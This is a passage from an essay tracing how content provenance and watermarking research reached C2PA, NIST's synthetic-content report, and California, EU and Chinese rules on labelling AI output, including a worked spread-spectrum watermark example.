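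Much of Microsoft's effort went into verifying video as it streams, a problem that Friedman's 1993 signing camera did not face because it took single photographs. A player cannot check a hash of a whole video until the download has finished, so the prototype hashes the video in chunks of a few seconds. It can arrange these hashes in a tree, where each higher hash is computed from the two below it, so that a player can check one chunk out of eight with three extra hashes instead of seven. England and colleagues expected up to a billion new manifests a day, or about 11,600 a second, and their public ledger recorded at least 30,000 a second in every test.

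The CAI published its own design in August 2020, in a white paper subtitled "Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution". Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues, in *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, proposed that each "assertion" record one fact, such as the camera model, and that a signed "claim" tie the assertions to the file. C2PA combines the two designs:

| | Microsoft's prototype | CAI white paper | C2PA |
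|---|---|---|---|
| Main signer | News publisher | Camera or editing software | Any of these, or an AI system |
| Signed record | Manifest | Claim with assertions | Manifest containing a claim and assertions |
| If a file loses its record | Database lookup or watermark | Copy stored in the cloud | Registry lookup, often through a watermark |

The two projects shared people from early on. Parsons's *CAI Achieves Milestone* lists the white paper's 11 authors, including one from each of Project Origin's four members. Microsoft's was Paul England, who was also the first author listed on the prototype. C2PA was founded in February 2021 and had a draft standard that September. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* says the work took eight months. It names seven steering committee members, none of them a university or research institute: Adobe, Arm, the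 BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Twitter and Truepic, which sells photo verification.

Both projects chose signatures because they expected detection to fail. Rosenthol and colleagues foresaw an "escalating arms race" between forgers and detectors. In its slides, Adobe (2020) supported this point by citing the 65% accuracy of the winner of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. That result can't explain the original choice, because Facebook published it in June 2020, seven months after the CAI was founded and five months after Microsoft described its prototype. It may have helped Adobe to persuade others.

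### People who worked in both periods

Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, the forensics researcher who helped to develop PhotoDNA, was one of the white paper's 11 authors, so the CAI had direct access to someone who knew how examiners find edits and how forgers hide them. The author list doesn't show which parts Farid wrote or whether the others took his advice. Another author, Sam Gregory, came from WITNESS, whose *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) assessed the proposal's effects on privacy and free expression. The design lets people remove an assertion, such as a photographer's name, while leaving a record that something was removed. One would expect WITNESS to ask for this kind of protection, though Parsons presents it as the group's common position.

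The clearest personal link to early watermarking is Henrique Malvar, the second author of Microsoft's prototype and an author of its 2026 study. *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (Kirovski and Malvar, 2003) describes how to hide marks in sound and defend them against attackers who try to estimate and remove them or misalign the detector. *Improved Spread Spectrum* (Malvar and Florencio, 2003) describes a way to stop the picture or sound from interfering with its own mark.

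Their idea works on the small example used earlier to explain spread-spectrum marks, where the four coefficients were 12, −7, 3 and −5 and the secret pattern was +1, −1, −1 and +1. Before marking, the detector's average is 2.75, which hides a mark that adds only 1. But the encoder has the original, so it can calculate the 2.75 and cancel it. To send a +1, it adds −1.75 times the pattern, which gives 10.25, −5.25, 4.75 and −6.75. The detector's average is then (10.25 + 5.25 − 4.75 − 6.75) ÷ 4 = 1. To send a −1, the encoder adds −3.75 times the pattern, and the average is −1.

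A real file has thousands of coefficients, so the picture's own average is small and cancelling it changes the picture very little. The method also withstands brightening, which can make simple quantisation marks unreadable. If every value rises by 10%, the average becomes 1.1, which the detector still decodes as +1. Malvar and Florencio report that the error probability fell by a factor of ten billion or more in some examples.

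Seventeen years later, Microsoft's prototype used a spread-spectrum watermark and cited this paper. In this case, a research result reached an ancestor of C2PA through a person who had produced it. The prototype made less use of what researchers knew about attacks. England and colleagues used no secret key for the mark so that anyone could read it. They protected its message with a digital signature, which stops a forger from inventing a message but not from copying a genuine mark into another file. Their published tests measured how audible the mark was in four YouTube videos, but not how hard it was to remove.

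Malvar must have known about such attacks, because he had published defences against them. The more likely explanation is that the mark only had to lead a viewer to the publisher's manifest. The viewer could then compare the file with the original, so a copied mark would mostly have wasted people's time. A keyless mark is much riskier when people treat it as proof that a picture came from AI. In 2026 Young and colleagues, who included Malvar, England and two others from the prototype team, called for extra safeguards before anyone opens a watermark detector to the public.

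The prototype's paper seems less informed about the history of signed photographs. It calls provenance systems against deepfakes "a new and relatively understudied area" and doesn't cite Friedman's work. The description is defensible if it refers only to deepfakes, which were barely two years old. But Friedman was mainly concerned with camera owners who wanted to cheat, while Microsoft's design relied on honest publishers with reputations to protect. Cameras came into C2PA mainly through the CAI, where Truepic had experience with them. Nobody can show that reading Friedman would have prevented Nikon's failure in 2025, which did not involve a leaked key.

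People in the industry now acknowledge the older work. In *The Paper Trail*, a panel discussion on AI and copyright, Bulger, Gonzalez Thomas and colleagues (2024) date many attribution techniques, including watermarking, to the 1990s. Leonard Rosenthol, the white paper's first author, was on the panel.

### From the White House to NIST

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated sound and pictures, along with tools for checking whether a company's system had made a particular file. The mark was to identify the service or model but didn't have to identify the user. California's law later required something very similar. The commitments did not define "robust" or mention that a public checking tool can help someone remove the mark.

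President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on methods for authenticating, labelling and detecting content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the report and published the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), in November 2024. The report covers the subjects listed in the order almost item by item, so the White House had largely settled the outline before NIST began reviewing the research.

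Later documents reused some of the order's wording. The order defined watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove", in order to verify an output's authenticity or its "provenance, modifications, or conveyance". NIST used the last phrase in its own definition, and so did Microsoft's 2026 study, which says it generally follows NIST's glossary. California's demand for marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove" may also have been influenced by the order, although two drafters could easily choose such ordinary words independently. A definition can pass from one policy document to another in this way without anyone consulting the research again.

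President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about two months after NIST approved its report. The report stayed available, but the order's plan for further federal guidance on labelling lost its legal basis.

### What NIST cited

NIST's bibliography has 155 entries. Three are repeats, which leaves 152 works. Only six, or about 4%, are research on watermarking or perceptual hashing from before 2015:

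- a 2000 paper by Jessica Fridrich and a colleague on perceptual hashes for watermarking
- a 2001 paper by Ching-Yung Lin and colleagues on marks that survive rotation and resizing
- a 2001 paper on a web service for testing marks with StirMark
- two 2001 papers by Sviatoslav Voloshynovskiy and colleagues on attacks and how to test against them
- a 2010 paper on hiding marks in the last binary digit of pixel values.

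None of the older works is about passive image forensics. A 2014 NIST guide to finding similar files comes closest, but it belongs to the neighbouring field of computer forensics.

The 4% figure overstates the neglect, because many of the 152 works are news stories, technical standards or papers on other subjects. About 35 are research papers on watermarking or perceptual hashing, and the six make up about a sixth of those. Around two thirds of the 35 date from 2023 or 2024.

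Several of the most important early results are missing from the bibliography in their original form, but most have a later substitute:

| Older result | Original listed? | Related work that NIST lists |
|---|---|---|
| Signing camera, 1993 | No | Current signature standards and C2PA's specification |
| Spread-spectrum marks, 1997 | No | A 2020 paper on marks in frequency coefficients |
| Attacks through a public detector, 1997–98 | No | A 2001 survey of attacks and several papers from 2023–24 |
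| Copied marks, 2000 | No | The same 2001 survey, by one of the attack's inventors |
| Identifying cameras by sensor noise, 2006 | No | A 2021 paper on using sensor noise to detect deepfakes |

Some of the papers NIST cites are linked to earlier watermarking research in ways that a count by publication date misses. NIST does not cite Ingemar Cox's 1997 paper, but it cites a 2001 paper by Lin that Cox co-wrote. It also cites the 2023 paper on Stable Signature, which a count by date classes as new research. Teddy Furon, who co-wrote that paper, ran the BOWS-2 contest and had spent years studying how watermarks fail.

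The main lesson of those years reached NIST, which lists "robust" and "secure" as separate qualities of a good watermark. This is clearer than the EU Code, which uses "robustness" for both. NIST's staff also explained why they set some older ideas aside. Fragile marks, for example, break at the slightest change, so they are of little help in recognising AI content after ordinary processing.

A bibliography is better evidence of where the writers looked than of what they knew or what influenced them. They may have known of results they left out, and a listed paper may have had no effect on the text. NIST cites two blog posts by Neal Krawetz, a forensic analyst and critic of C2PA, so a critic could reach the government's experts without publishing in a journal.

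### The California bills

In Sacramento, committee staff write an analysis of each bill for lawmakers. It explains the problem the bill addresses, summarises the arguments for and against it, and lists the organisations that have taken a position. These analyses are good evidence of who publicly tried to influence a bill, but weaker evidence of who supplied its wording, which may have come from a private meeting or a sponsor's draft.

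The wording of Josh Becker's bill, SB 942, suggests that its drafters were not very familiar with C2PA's standard. The bill calls a visible label a "manifest" disclosure and a hidden one a "latent" disclosure, whereas in C2PA's standard a manifest is hidden data. Someone who knew the standard well would probably have avoided using "manifest" in a conflicting sense. But lawyers have long used both words in their ordinary senses, so the wording doesn't show that the drafters knew nothing about C2PA.

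A second bill from 2024 gives better evidence of company influence. AB 3211, by state Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have required provenance data from AI systems and cameras and made large platforms show it. In April a software trade group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft called the bill unworkable. By August, after amendments, Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it. The bill died without a final vote in the Senate. In 2025 Wicks introduced AB 853, which added duties for platforms and capture devices to Becker's law.

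The companies clearly had a chance to shape AB 3211, and their change of position shows that the amendments mattered to them. The later law's reference to "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body also suits the members of C2PA. Yet Microsoft isn't happy with the result. Young and colleagues complain that legislators have demanded measures that are "not technically feasible", and they also criticise the reference to specifications.

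### From a closed negotiation to a public draft

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, would have required people who used AI to make deepfakes to say so, but it didn't require AI companies to mark their output. That duty was in the text that negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Such negotiations are held in private, so the public record doesn't show who first proposed the duty or what research they had read.

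Recital 133, which explains the duty, lists suitable techniques: watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of provenance, logging and fingerprints. The list is weak evidence that legislators drew on watermarking research, because employees of any large AI company would also recognise nearly all of these techniques. The word "robust" in Article 50 is weak evidence too, since EU experts had used it in their 2019 ethics guidelines for AI in general and it could have come from there.

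That December, the Parliament's research service published a briefing, *Generative AI and watermarking*, which warned of "strong technical limitations" in the accuracy and robustness of current watermarks. The briefing already describes the political agreement, so it came too late to influence the main decision. The phrase "as far as technically feasible" in Article 50(2) suggests that someone in the negotiations had raised similar doubts.

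Europe's drafting became much easier to follow once work on the EU Code began in September 2025. The AI Office appointed six independent experts, including Bontcheva, to lead it. More than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rights holders and governments took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation and published two drafts before the final text.

Three of the six experts led the group on marking and detection. Its chair, Kalina Bontcheva, is a computer scientist who works on language and disinformation, and one vice-chair, Dino Pedreschi, specialises in data mining. The other vice-chair, Christian Riess, comes from image forensics. In 2012 Riess and colleagues compared methods for finding regions copied and pasted within a photograph, in the journal that the field had founded in 2006. Luisa Verdoliva, one of his co-authors on FaceForensics++, also co-wrote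 the ten-author retrospective by Barni and colleagues. Riess helped to lead the group that wrote the Code's technical requirements, which was a far more direct route into rule-making than a citation. Farid, by comparison, was one of 11 authors on C2PA's predecessors.

The published drafts show when a requirement changed, and the written comments can show who had asked for the change. Even a close match between a comment and a change proves little about whose comment caused it if several groups made the same request for different reasons. For instance, forensics researchers could have opposed compulsory forensic detectors because the detectors make mistakes, while AI companies could have opposed them because of the cost.

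### China's route through technical guidance

China regulated earlier and set the details through technical standards. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" have required services to label AI content and keep logs, and have banned people from removing the labels. In August 2023 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance that called for hidden watermarks in AI images, sound and video. The binding measures and national standard of 2025 require hidden labels in metadata but only encourage watermarks.

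China's regulators may have retreated from watermarks for the same practical reasons that some platforms read C2PA manifests and ignore watermarks. Metadata is easier to add, and platforms can read a standard field without obtaining each company's detector. A lack of local expertise is an unlikely reason, since Chinese researchers have held a national workshop on information hiding since 1999.

### Why some results travelled and others did not

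Deadlines partly explain why some older research didn't reach the standard-setters and legislators. C2PA wrote its draft in eight months, and the EU's experts had about nine months from the launch of their work to the final text, which appeared 53 days before Article 50 took effect. People working at that speed rely on recent surveys and what they already know. But deadlines don't explain why only some old results were missed. NIST's staff found two 2001 papers on watermark attacks, which cover copied marks and public detectors and can be read in an afternoon.

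Companies had more influence on C2PA than on any law, because they wrote the standard. Signed metadata suited Adobe, whose software could record each edit, and Microsoft, whose cloud could host the registries. It was also technically sound for publishers who want to prove that a video is theirs. The companies brought expertise too. Malvar's knowledge of watermarks reached the prototype because he worked at Microsoft, as did Cormac Herley, who had called watermarking nonsense in 2002. Academics writing the standard alone might have focused more on attacks and less on whether a browser could check a video while it was streaming.

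Commercial influence best explains the gaps where a company would have to pay for a measure or reveal an embarrassing number. For example, the final EU Code no longer requires companies to report the attack success rate. Influence does not explain well why history such as Friedman's camera was forgotten, since including it would have cost nothing.

Earlier work was probably overlooked because researchers in different disciplines read different literature. Watermarking developed within signal processing, signatures belong to cryptography, and most of the new work on AI text and images comes from machine learning. The fields also use the same words differently. Microsoft used "fragile" in its prototype for a watermark that survives light editing but breaks under heavy editing, which watermarking researchers call semi-fragile. Someone searching for earlier work under "fragile" could easily miss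 it.

The field was also hard to search. It had no journal of its own until 2006, so its most useful warnings from around 2000 are scattered across conferences on signal processing, cryptography and electronic imaging. Barni and colleagues note that research on perceptual hashing has since largely moved to conferences on image search.

Barni and colleagues write that early marketing "oversold watermarking as a silver bullet against piracy", which may also help explain why the next generation started afresh. After the DVD and music schemes failed, companies had little reason to advertise a new system as based on them. Watermarking researchers were also slow to treat identifying AI output as their problem. In 2023, when the White House was collecting promises about watermarks for AI, the watermarking section of the field's retrospective listed supermarket barcodes and plastic recycling as promising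 new uses and did not mention AI output.
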